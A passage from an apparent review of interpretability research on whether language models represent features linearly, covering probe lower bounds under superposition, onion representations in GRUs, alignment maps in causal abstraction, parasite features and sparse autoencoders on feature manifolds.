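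The lower bound has to cover probes that differ from the stored directions. Garg and colleagues put the products bᵢ·aⱼ into a matrix, where bᵢ is the probe for feature i and aⱼ is the direction of feature j. The rank of this matrix is at most d. But a matrix with entries near 1 on the diagonal and tiny entries everywhere else must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Counting these pairs shows that at least one probe picks up that much interference from each of 2k different features. At least k of those features push the reading in the same direction, so when all k are active together, the probe is off by more than ε.

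*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical comparison for a million features with 100 active at once, setting the unknown constants to 1. The table adds results from the same formulas for 10 active features.

| Features active at once | Dimensions for non-linear decoding | Dimensions for linear decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 |
| 100 | 920 | 20,000 |

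A typical model with 4,096 dimensions would have room for non-linear decoding with either 10 or 100 active features, but for linear decoding only with 10. The row for 100 is just an illustration, however, because Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound for ε above k^(3/2)·√(5/m). That limit is about 2.2 with 100 active features, and an error that large is meaningless for values between −1 and 1. With 10 active features the limit is 0.07, so the theorem does apply, but both kinds of decoding fit in 4,096 dimensions.

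The bounds also apply to the worst combination of features, and typical combinations are much easier to read. If a model with 4,096 dimensions stores features along random directions and 100 are active with a value of 1, the interference in one reading is typically about √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16. A probe with its threshold at 0.5 would be wrong only about 0.07% of the time, so it would seem nearly perfect when tested. Across a million features, though, the same error rate gives about 700 false alarms per activation, compared with 100 features that are actually active. Superposition can therefore make it impossible to read all features reliably at once, even when any single feature is easy to read.

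It is also unclear whether a model could use what linear probes miss. Each neuron in the next MLP starts with a weighted sum, just as a probe does. Garg and colleagues show that for features that are either present or absent, adding an offset and an increasing activation function does not improve on the lower bound. A model would have to combine several neurons or layers to decode more than a linear probe can. Garg and colleagues leave open the capacity of two-layer decoders, and their theorems do not show that language models decode features this way.

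### Probes on new combinations of features

A probe can also look perfect because its training data lacks the feature combinations on which it fails. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with values from 0 to 1, and two are active at a time. In the training data, the first feature occurs with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third never occur together. We want a probe that detects when the first feature is above 0.5.

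The probe (1, 0.58) gives readings of 1, 0 and −1 for one unit of each feature. On the training data, its reading is either the value of the first feature or a number that is at most zero, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every case correctly. If the first feature is 0.9 and the third is 0.8, the reading is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which is below the threshold, and the probe misses the first feature. With random values, it misses three quarters of the cases it should detect in this new combination.

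No other linear probe can solve the problem, because its vector would have to be perpendicular to both the second and the third direction, and only the zero vector is. A non-linear decoder can solve it, because each pair of features fills its own third of the plane. The angle of the activation shows which pair is active, and the activation's coordinates then determine the two values.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this kind of failure on artificial data with far more features. With up to 500 features, linear probes were right on about 83% of new combinations. Sparse coding, which solves a separate minimisation problem for each activation, reached 92% with directions learned from the data and about 97% with the true directions. With many more features, sparse coding could no longer learn the right directions and was less accurate than the linear probes.

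Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes on the raw activations. Their learned directions were substantially wrong, and replacing their encoder with the slower minimisation did not help. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead blamed the encoder in the abstract of the conference version, and reported that replacing it did help. The updated version contradicts this, so the cause of the failure is uncertain.

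The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show how linear probes could fail on a language model, but they do not show that this happens. On eight text-classification datasets, using activations from Gemma 2 2B, linear probes averaged 95.6%, sparse coding 95.8% and sparse autoencoders 94.6%. These datasets do not hold back particular combinations of features for testing, and the team knows of no public benchmark that does.

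### Storing position as magnitude

The clearest example of a feature that a network uses but linear probes can't read comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30. A GRU reads one token at a time and stores all its memory in a single vector, called the state. GRUs of every size tested repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly.

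The smallest networks store a token's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. In a simplified version, the state after reading a sequence is

h = e₁ + 0.4e₂ + 0.16e₃ + …

where eⱼ is the vector of the j-th token. The first token dominates, because all the later weights together add up to less than 0.67. The output layer therefore picks the first token. The network then receives that token as its next input and subtracts its vector, which leaves the second token as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, since the network peels off one layer at a time. A toy model built in this way, with the factor 0.4, repeated all its test sequences correctly.

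A linear probe can't read the later positions, even if every token has its own perpendicular direction. Suppose we want to know whether the third of three tokens is "b". The amount of "b" in the state is 0.16 if "b" appears only in third place, 0.4 if only in second place, and 0.56 if in both. Listing all the possible amounts in order gives

0, 0.16, 0.4, 0.56, 1, 1.16, 1.4, 1.56

and the correct answer alternates between no and yes, so no threshold works. Looking at the amounts of other tokens doesn't help. Any weighted sum that changes when the third token changes from "a" to "b" changes about six times as much when the first token does.

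Csordás and colleagues tried three interventions on the trained networks. The first was a version of DAS that gave each position its own linear subspace and swapped these subspaces between sequences. The second did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The third was based on magnitude, and replaced one token with another at position j by adding

sⱼ(e_new − e_old)

where the scale sⱼ changes with the position, mainly exponentially. They learned both the scales and the token vectors from data. An intervention succeeded if the network then produced exactly the intended sequence.

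| Width of the state | Linear, single tokens | Linear, pairs | Magnitude-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the magnitude-based intervention worked. Without the exponential change in scale, its accuracy was only 21%. But the full intervention also worked in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success shows that a network uses an onion representation only if the linear interventions also fail.

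Probing supported the same conclusion. At a width of 64, a linear probe got every token right in 1% of sequences and a small neural network did so in 4%, while a probe that peeled off one token at a time did so in 97%. A probe that got about half the tokens right would decode a full seven-token sequence less than 1% of the time, so some individual tokens may still be linearly readable. The first token should be, since the linear output layer has to pick it out.

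The networks' small size alone doesn't explain the failure, because a state of 64 numbers has room for a code that linear methods can read. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive their own output while repeating the sequence, which makes peeling impossible. At a width of 64, these networks solved the task perfectly, a linear probe decoded 89% of their sequences, and the linear intervention on pairs worked 95% of the time.

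The magnitude-based intervention still steers with fixed vectors, since the vector that changes "b" to "c" in second place is the same whatever the other tokens are. Linear access fails because the vectors for one token at different positions point in the same direction, at least in the simplified version. In the actual experiment, each coordinate had its own scale, so the directions could differ somewhat. Onion representations are thus close to the reverse of an inert direction, which a probe can read but which can't be used for steering.

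This code suits a network that recalls a sequence in order, but it gives no direct access to a particular position, for example the fifth token. Csordás and colleagues did not test any transformers, but they suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since those models also have to fit many features into limited space.

### Is there an example in a pretrained language model?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) stated in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that no pretrained large language model was known to realise a causal variable non-linearly. A causal variable here is a quantity in an algorithm that the network implements, such as the sum in an addition problem. Circular and helical representations don't count as non-linear here, because they lie in linear subspaces that researchers can find and swap with linear methods.

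None of the later candidates is a clear example. In their 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues list onion representations only for GRUs. Their counterexamples for pretrained language models are mostly circles and spirals. They also list a "centroid affinity" representation of the token "an" in GPT-2 Large, but they don't require evidence that later layers use a listed feature in that form. They also include the rare relations that linear formulas could not capture. The model may represent these relations non-linearly, or it may represent them linearly in a way that the method missed.

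Research on refusal offers another candidate. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trained non-linear intervention that changed refusal in two models much more effectively than the same intervention restricted to a linear map. As with curved steering, this does not show that the models store the feature non-linearly, because the gain could come from adjusting the change to each activation.

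The lack of a known example is only weak evidence that none exists, because most causal methods intervene on linear subspaces and would miss an onion representation. Csordás and colleagues found theirs only after two linear hypotheses had failed and they had examined how the network's gates closed over time. But the board in Othello-GPT also looked non-linear until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs. In a convincing example from a language model, linear interventions would fail under several plausible definitions of the feature, and a non-linear intervention would succeed. The non-linear intervention would also have to be simple, because a flexible enough alignment map may fit algorithms that the model does not run.

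## Can causal tests tell a linear encoding from a non-linear one?

A probe shows that an activation contains some information, and an intervention is supposed to show that the model uses it. But to swap a feature between two activations, researchers first have to decide which part of the activation holds the feature, which means assuming something about how the model encodes it. The test misses features that the model uses if this assumption is too narrow, and it can succeed for features that the model does not have if the assumption is too broad.

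### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions and DAS, describes an algorithm as a graph of variables, each of which depends on earlier ones. One example task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this task first computes two variables, whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair does, and then compares them.

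For the base input (A, A, B, C), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". In the source input (D, E, F, F), the first pair does not match. If we run the algorithm on the base but take the first variable from the source, neither pair matches and the answer becomes "yes". A network implements the algorithm if, for any choice of inputs and variables, the corresponding swap inside the network has the same effect on its answer as the swap in the algorithm has on the algorithm's answer.

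The swap works as in DAS, with an alignment map φ in place of the rotation. The choice of allowed maps is therefore an assumption about the encoding:

- If φ must leave activations as they are, each variable needs its own neurons.
- If φ can be a rotation, each variable needs its own linear subspace, and these subspaces must be perpendicular.
- If φ can be any invertible linear map, the subspaces no longer have to be perpendicular.
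- If φ can be non-linear, a variable can have almost any encoding.

The step from rotations to general linear maps looks small, but it matters a great deal. When we swap a single coordinate under a linear map, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base)) w

The vector r, which comes from the map, reads the feature, and the vector w, which comes from the map's inverse, writes it back. The only constraint on them is r·w = 1. They are the same vector if the map is a rotation, but they can differ under a general linear map, which then amounts to a linear probe joined to a steering vector.

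Allowing this makes sense because rotations can fail to align a variable even when its encoding is linear. In the earlier example, a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). To swap "cat" alone, we have to read along (1, −1) and write along (1, 0). A rotation can't do this with one coordinate, because it reads and writes along the same vector.

### Any algorithm in any network

With non-linear maps, the problem is that the test becomes too easy to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some alignment map gives perfect agreement between any algorithm and any network under five conditions:

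1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. Without interventions, the network gives the same answers as the algorithm.

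A layer with two neurons illustrates the proof. Let the map send the activation for input number i to the point (i, i), so that either coordinate identifies the input. Swapping in the first coordinate of input j gives the point (j, i). No input produces this point unless j = i, so we can pair it with any unused activation. We choose one from which the network gives the algorithm's answer for base i and source j. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. If j = i, the swap changes nothing, so the network must already give the correct answer for input i.

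In this construction, the map computes the answer and the network only outputs it. The map is a huge lookup table, so the theorem does not imply that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps, using reversible neural networks whose complexity they could vary.

The first test used the task with two pairs and a small network with three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, the algorithm above aligned much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which would suggest that the two variables are hard to reach linearly at that layer. With a non-linear map, the alignment was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

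For one algorithm, whose only intermediate variable was a copy of the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every map. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples for this algorithm but not 1.28 million, so it was probably too small to learn the lookup table that the theorem describes.

The second test used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Prompts had the form "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, recording whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size.

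A model with random weights violates the fifth condition, since it can't solve the task. But the condition matters only when a swap leaves the activation unchanged, which will rarely happen with two different texts.

### The dilemma and a way to soften it

These results create what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they assume the linear representation hypothesis instead of testing it, and a failure could mean that the network lacks the variable or that it encodes the variable non-linearly. If they allow every map, success is guaranteed in principle and reveals nothing about the network. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers working on probes faced the same problem, which is why Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks.

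The training history of the 410-million-parameter model hints at a linear encoding. The model started to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map aligned it almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Rotations improved along with the model's performance and came close to perfect alignment only at the end. Rotations may therefore track something that the model learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say that they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so a rotation may learn part of the task too.

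In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to Hilary Putnam and John Searle's argument that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept a loose definition. On their view, a strange alignment map still gives real control over the network, so the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But the map may not explain much, because a good explanation should also predict what happens on inputs nobody has tried.

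Suppose a child solves the task with pairs of shapes and faces. If the child compares two judgements of sameness, we would expect them to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too. A lookup table built from shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on unusual versions of a task. One version asked whether a price lay between two numbers but gave the price in an unfamiliar currency.

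Sutter and colleagues had run a test of this kind in an appendix. In their main experiment, the same names could appear in both the training and test prompts. When they used different names for the two sets, even complex maps failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, a non-linear map still aligned perfectly and a rotation did reasonably well.

This weakens the dilemma considerably, since a map that works only on familiar names has probably memorised them, but it does not settle whether the encoding is linear. The non-linear map beat the rotation on the trained model, which could mean that part of the encoding is non-linear. A flexible map could also compute the variable on its own, by comparing the names, each of which the model stores linearly.

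### Illusions with a single direction

Restricting the maps to rotations rules out lookup tables, but the test can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described an "interpretability illusion" that arises when researchers swap activations along one direction or within a small subspace. The swap changes the output as the proposed feature would, but does so by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

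Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but changing it would affect later layers. Swapping only the first coordinate between two ordinary inputs therefore has no effect on later layers, and neither does swapping only the second, because it is 0 in both.

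The next swap is along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, with the base at (−1, 0) and the source at (1, 0). The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along v is (1, 1), so the base moves to (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1. If the base and source trade places, the second coordinate goes from 0 to −1. An experimenter would conclude that the model stores the feature along the diagonal and uses it, but no ordinary input affects the output through this plane. Swapping both coordinates at once reveals the mistake, because it moves the base to (1, 0) and the output stays the same.

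Makelov and colleagues concluded only that such a swap needs further evidence to show that the subspace is the one the model uses. Several of the researchers behind DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and attributed the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions.

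The dispute is partly about whether a direction is suspect because later layers ignore part of it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reply that a model can store a feature along a direction that is not perpendicular to the directions later layers ignore. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) with the feature and (−1, −1) without it, and later layers read only the second coordinate. The diagonal is still a good description of how the model stores the feature, even though the change in the first coordinate, which is half of every swap along the diagonal, has no effect.

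The reply is convincing on this point, but the two examples still differ. In the second, the coordinate that affects the output varies with the feature on ordinary inputs, whereas in the first it does so only when someone intervenes. Researchers can check this from recorded activations once they know which part of the direction affects the output.

### Parasite features

In the first example above, the swap pushes the model into a state that ordinary inputs never produce, which might make the illusion detectable. *Parasite Features* describes a related failure that can occur without such a state. In this failure, an alignment map combines a direction that separates the inputs by one feature with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

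The paper starts with an invented grammar rule in which the subject's gender determines the verb's number. "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A competent model does not follow this rule. Suppose we copy such a model and add one neuron that is −1 for men and 1 for women. Because the neuron has no outgoing connections, the copy behaves exactly like the original. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map that reads the new neuron and writes along the verb direction makes the model appear to follow the invented rule.

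Real models don't need the extra neuron, because they usually contain directions that separate inputs by features irrelevant to the task. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature if one direction separates the two classes, another direction steers the output once an activation passes a threshold along it, and the classes are far enough apart compared with the variation within each class.

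The formula for a swap shows where the third condition comes from. Let r be the separating direction and s the steering direction, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The map writes along w = r + λs, so a swap moves the activation along s by

λ r·(h_source − h_base)

The factor λ must be large enough for a swap between classes to cross the threshold, but small enough for a swap within a class to stay short of it. Suppose readings along r lie between 0.9 and 1.1 for one class and between −1.1 and −0.9 for the other. All activations start at 0 along s, and the output changes when the value along s goes above 1 or below −1. Two activations from different classes differ by at least 1.8 along r, and two from the same class by at most 0.2, so a wide range of λ works, from about 0.56 to 5.

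A second theorem covers rotations. Its conditions are stricter because a rotation can't amplify the difference between classes. The construction in its proof moves the activation along s by half of that difference. In the example, half the difference is between 0.9 and 1.1, so the swap would succeed for some pairs and fail for others. If the classes were twice as far apart, the swap would always succeed.

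The proof also assumes that the model gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. This holds for addition if the model can add, but not for the invented grammar rule, because the model writes "is" after "the woman". For that rule, the experiments required only that a swap between two subjects of the same gender change nothing.

Sutter and colleagues used a map with little more freedom than a rotation. It rotates the activation and then applies a linear map to two of its coordinates, one of which the researchers swap. On Pythia 1B, this map made gender determine whether the verb was singular or plural in new sentences, much more effectively than a rotation did. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best swap with this map made the verb that fits the invented rule about 17 times more likely relative to the other verb, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the figure was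 about 12 times for both kinds of map. Rotations can apparently also produce quite strong parasites in practice, although the paper doesn't explain why GPT-2 Medium differs.

The richer map made the appropriate verb about 74 times more likely when Pythia 1B followed the real rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs. The parasite effects are weaker, but they would look like clear successes without this result for comparison.

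### The carry digit in Llama 3.1 8B

That parasite would mislead nobody, because English verbs don't agree with gender. The carry digit in addition is more worrying, because a model might well use an algorithm that includes it. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tests for methods that locate variables in models, includes the carry as a plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B.

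The test copies the carry from one sum into another. The last digits of 27 + 64 produce a carry, while those of 18 + 11 do not. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama answers over 99% of these sums correctly, but rotations could not align the carry.

The slightly richer map succeeded where rotations had failed. Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this means the model has a carry variable with a slightly more complicated linear encoding.

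First, they removed the plane that the map had found at layer 20. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. A carry occurs for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so a model that depended on this plane to carry should get many sums wrong without it. The drop was larger than the typical variation between random planes (0.13 points), so the model may make some use of the plane. That would be unsurprising, since the plane contains a direction that can change the answer.

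They also moved activations from randomly chosen sums to points all over the plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay on either side, in a direction perpendicular to the one that separated the groups. For grammatical number agreement in Pythia 1B, by contrast, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

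The final test used the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. It worked at least 96.6% of the time for every number. No sensible method of addition would add 7 to a sum when the last digits produce a carry, so the map's success with 10 is little evidence that the model carries.

These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama. The model could encode one non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues note, or linearly somewhere else. Or it might add without carrying, as in the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for GPT-J.

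### Which checks separate a used encoding from a spurious one?

Each of the checks above can fail in a different way. Removal gives a false negative when the model has a second copy of the feature or when later layers compensate for the damage. This may be why removing the language direction from Qwen's early layers had no effect, even though the direction could switch the language on. Removal also requires a task that the model performs, so it could not test the invented grammar rule. A large drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than a small one, as long as removing random directions does much less damage.

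The maps of the plane, which Sutter and colleagues call intervention landscapes, are more informative because they show directly whether inputs with different values of a feature already lie in regions with different outputs. They are also more reliable than checking whether the separating and steering directions are perpendicular, because angles change with the choice of units. But a landscape can only be drawn for a plane, and the non-linear maps for Pythia swapped half of all the coordinates, which is too many dimensions to draw. A landscape can also be misleading if two features are correlated in the test data. For example, if most of the women in the prompts appeared in plural phrases, a gender direction would seem to control the verb legitimately.

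Testing on new inputs catches maps that memorise but not parasites, which seriously limits the proposal to judge explanations by how well they generalise. In another experiment, *Parasite Features* trained a map on Llama to make the topic of a review determine its sentiment, so that entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. The test prompts used only new nouns and adjectives, such as "concert" and "breakfast", yet the swap still made the intended sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The map generalised because the model does represent both topic and sentiment in a general way, and only the link between them was spurious.

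A better test of the link is to try the same map on cases where it should fail, such as a network with random weights or the absurd rule that a carry adds 7. These controls play the same role as random labels do for probes. If the map does equally well on them, its success on the plausible hypothesis is weak evidence for that hypothesis. But this does not make the plausible hypothesis false, and a map that fails on the absurd rule could still exploit a spurious link that is easier to build.

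Limiting the map's complexity reduces all these risks but doesn't remove them. Rotations are the safest of the common choices, but they miss features that overlap and produced a strong parasite in GPT-2 Medium. Another option is to fix the map's formula in advance and learn only a few numbers, which is close to what Csordás and colleagues did in their magnitude-based intervention on recurrent networks. They also compared networks that could peel off tokens with networks that could not. The same linear test had different results for the two groups, which is good evidence about the encoding because the groups differed in a known way. A comparable result for a pretrained language model would be much more convincing than a high score from one flexible map.

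## Do the counterexamples refute the hypothesis or narrow it?

Interventions on the weekday circle and the number helix changed models' answers, which is much better evidence against the linear representation hypothesis than a failed probe. These results refute the claim that every feature a language model uses is a single direction. Researchers disagree about how much else the results refute, mostly because they disagree about what "linear" and "feature" should mean.

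### Can a circle be linear?

Chris Olah, who helped write *Toy Models of Superposition*, took up this question in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He thought the earlier paper had run two claims together: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Mathematical linearity requires two things:

- When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors.
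- When a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction.

Olah cares more about mathematical linearity, meaning that features add and scale, than about whether every feature is one-dimensional. Most interpretability methods can adapt with little change if some features turn out to be multi-dimensional. But if features don't add and scale, researchers have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to think about a model's weights.

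A circle can meet both conditions. If a text mentions Monday and rain, the model can add Monday's point on the circle to the direction for rain, and the two won't interfere much as long as the circle's plane is nearly perpendicular to that direction. Scaling requires each day to have its own ray from the origin, with distance along the ray representing intensity. Engels and colleagues saw something like this in GPT-2. The main direction of variation in their weekday group was an intensity, which also set the circle's radius, so they describe the whole shape as a cone.

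The definition is lenient, but it excludes some representations, such as the onion representations of small recurrent networks. These fail the second condition because the length of a token's vector encodes position rather than intensity.

Olah also explains why so much evidence for directions still holds under the changed definition. Each ray has one fixed meaning, so probing for "Tuesday" still means looking for a direction. But a circle contains infinitely many rays, and none of them is special. He suggests that treating them as one feature is more natural if the representation is continuous, for example if midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. The weekday circle fits this condition poorly, since Gupta and colleagues found seven separate states.

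An early version of the paper by Engels and colleagues helped to start this discussion, and the published version adopts the distinction. It splits the hypothesis into the claim that every representation lies along a line and the claim that an activation is a sparse sum of representations, and disputes only the claim about lines. In place of the usual sum, Engels and colleagues propose

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

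where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers, such as a weekday's two coordinates, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span that feature's subspace. The subspaces of different features are nearly orthogonal.

This departs less from the old formula than it seems to, because the formula still holds for a circle if the horizontal and vertical coordinates are two separate terms. Engels and colleagues note that their version is a stricter form of the old one. But the circle rules out treating each term as a feature in its own right.

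### Claims that can fail

No counterexample can refute the weak form, as Lee and colleagues complain. In the comments on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith says that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the strong form, and that this is a common move.

Redefining a feature can be legitimate. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs in Othello-GPT, they also tested the new labels by steering the model. Redefinition is an evasion when someone changes the definition only to explain away a result.

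Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to state its terms in advance. Besides the model, the place in the model and the inputs, it has to specify the feature's target value y(x) for each input x, a loss that measures errors, and a tolerance ε. The model linearly represents the feature if some W and b satisfy

E[loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

where E is the average over the inputs. The model also uses this representation if a specified intervention on h changes the output in the way that changing the feature should.

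We can try this on two relations that Hernandez and colleagues studied in GPT-J. For countries and capitals, the place is the country's token in a middle layer, the inputs are countries whose capitals the model knows, and the target is the final activation from which the model predicts the capital. We count an error when the linear formula and the model give different answers, and accept errors in up to half of cases. Lee and colleagues cite this relation as one that a linear formula captures well, so the claim passes. With the same settings for companies and their chief executives, the claim fails because no linear method came close to matching the model in half of cases. The condition for use is harder to judge, because the evidence is mainly a correlation across relations.

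Even the failure is uncertain if we take the definition literally. The definition is met if any suitable W and b exist, but Hernandez and colleagues tried only a few ways of finding them. GPT-J answered correctly for just 69 companies, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, some linear map can almost always send 69 activations to any 69 targets. The definition must therefore also require the map to work on examples that weren't used to choose it.

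The definition allows the target to be a vector, so the weekday circle meets both conditions if the target is the day's two coordinates. Lee and colleagues count the circle as a counterexample, but both conclusions can be correct because they concern different targets. The pair of coordinates is a linear function of the position on the circle, while a single number that rises from Monday to Sunday is not. Stating the target at least makes it clear what people disagree about.

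Claims this precise each cover very little. A linear method's success with capitals in GPT-J doesn't support using it on another feature or a later model. Lee and colleagues accept this. They say that if a study assumed linearity without testing it, its findings still stand as observations about that model, but its choice of method is less justified.

### Knowledge without a feature

Smith's main argument against the strong form relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation, not on circles. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a direction might stand for Arabic text. It represents something tacitly if it behaves as though it knew the thing, but no part of it stands for that knowledge.

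Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It may prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep rated the first one higher. The program has to record the choice but may not record the reasons anywhere. Smith adds that explicit representation has to stop somewhere. If a player picks a move by consulting a board in their head, something must still pick the move on that inner board, and eventually some mechanism has to act without consulting another representation.

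This convinces me that a model can have knowledge that its features don't represent, but it doesn't show that the features themselves are non-linear. A defender could limit the strong form to values that the network computes and passes on, which would exclude tacit knowledge. But then a complete list of features wouldn't describe everything the model can do, which undermines the proposal to check a model's safety by going through such a list. The chess example is also not closely analogous to a language model, because AlphaZero's search runs outside its network. Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind in a language model's weights, and offers the example only as a clear case of tacit computation.

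### Features that do not add up

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq questions another assumption, that a model's features add up to its activation. He imagines a model that represents each of 1,000 animals as a direction in a 50-dimensional subspace. Fifty other directions in the same subspace represent attributes such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model read the animal directions, for example to retrieve facts about elephants. Other parts read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal in the room may be a problem for people with allergies.

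A two-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Let "size" be (1, 0), "furriness" be (0, 1) and "bear" be (0.8, 0.6), and suppose that a text about a bear produces the activation (0.8, 0.6). Dot products with the three directions give 1 for "bear", 0.8 for "size" and 0.6 for "furriness", so the model can read all three linearly. But adding the three features in these amounts gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the activation, because "bear" alone accounts for the whole activation and so do "size" and "furriness" together. Halving the amounts would correct the sum, but they would no longer match the dot products.

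Garg and colleagues showed that features stored as a sum are not necessarily easy to read. Bushnaq gives an example of features that are easy to read but don't form a sum. His example is a problem for sparse autoencoders, which assume one dictionary for everything. If the dictionary holds only animals, any part of the model that reads "size" appears to depend on 1,000 separate animal features, and if it holds only attributes, every fact about elephants appears to depend on 50 attribute features.

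Bushnaq counts "bear" as a feature because parts of the model respond to that direction in particular. One could object that only the attributes are real features, because this model has no concept of a bear apart from them and couldn't distinguish a bear from another animal with exactly the same attributes. I think Bushnaq's criterion is better, since it depends on what the model does. But his example is hypothetical, and he guesses that such cases are common without pointing to one in a trained model.

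### A geometry instead of a direction

Wurgaft and colleagues propose looking for the right geometry rather than the right direction. They treat steering as finding the shortest path between two activations, which depends on how distance is measured. With ordinary distance, the shortest path is a straight line, which is linear steering. If distance is defined to be longer through regions where activations rarely lie, the shortest path follows the activation manifold. Distance can also measure how much the model's output changes along the path. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the last two measures to agree because they think both reflect the same structure of concepts.

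Linear steering is a special case in this framework, so finding a straight feature could not refute it. The claim that the two measures agree could fail, and in the experiments they agreed only partly. The framework also adds little for a feature with only two values, because there are no intermediate values to steer through.

The proposal is compatible with Olah's definition, since a feature that lies on a curve within a small subspace can still add to other features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) models each activation as a sum of points, one from the curve or surface of every feature that is present. If every curve is a ray, the model reduces to the original hypothesis.

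### What sparse autoencoders do with a curve

A sparse autoencoder describes activations with directions whether or not the features are directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. As in GPT-2, the directions spread around the circle, each active on its own arc. Adding more directions kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens.

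Michaud and colleagues worry that this leaves fewer directions for rare features. Suppose one common feature lies on a curve, and covering it with n directions leaves a loss of n^(−β). The other features are ordinary directions, and the i-th most common one appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). One more direction on the curve then reduces the loss by about βn^(−(1+β)), while learning the i-th ordinary feature reduces it in proportion to i^(−(1+α)). The best allocation balances these two gains, so the number of ordinary features learned grows as

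i ∝ n^((1+β)/(1+α))

If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below 1 and the curve takes up a growing share of the dictionary. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

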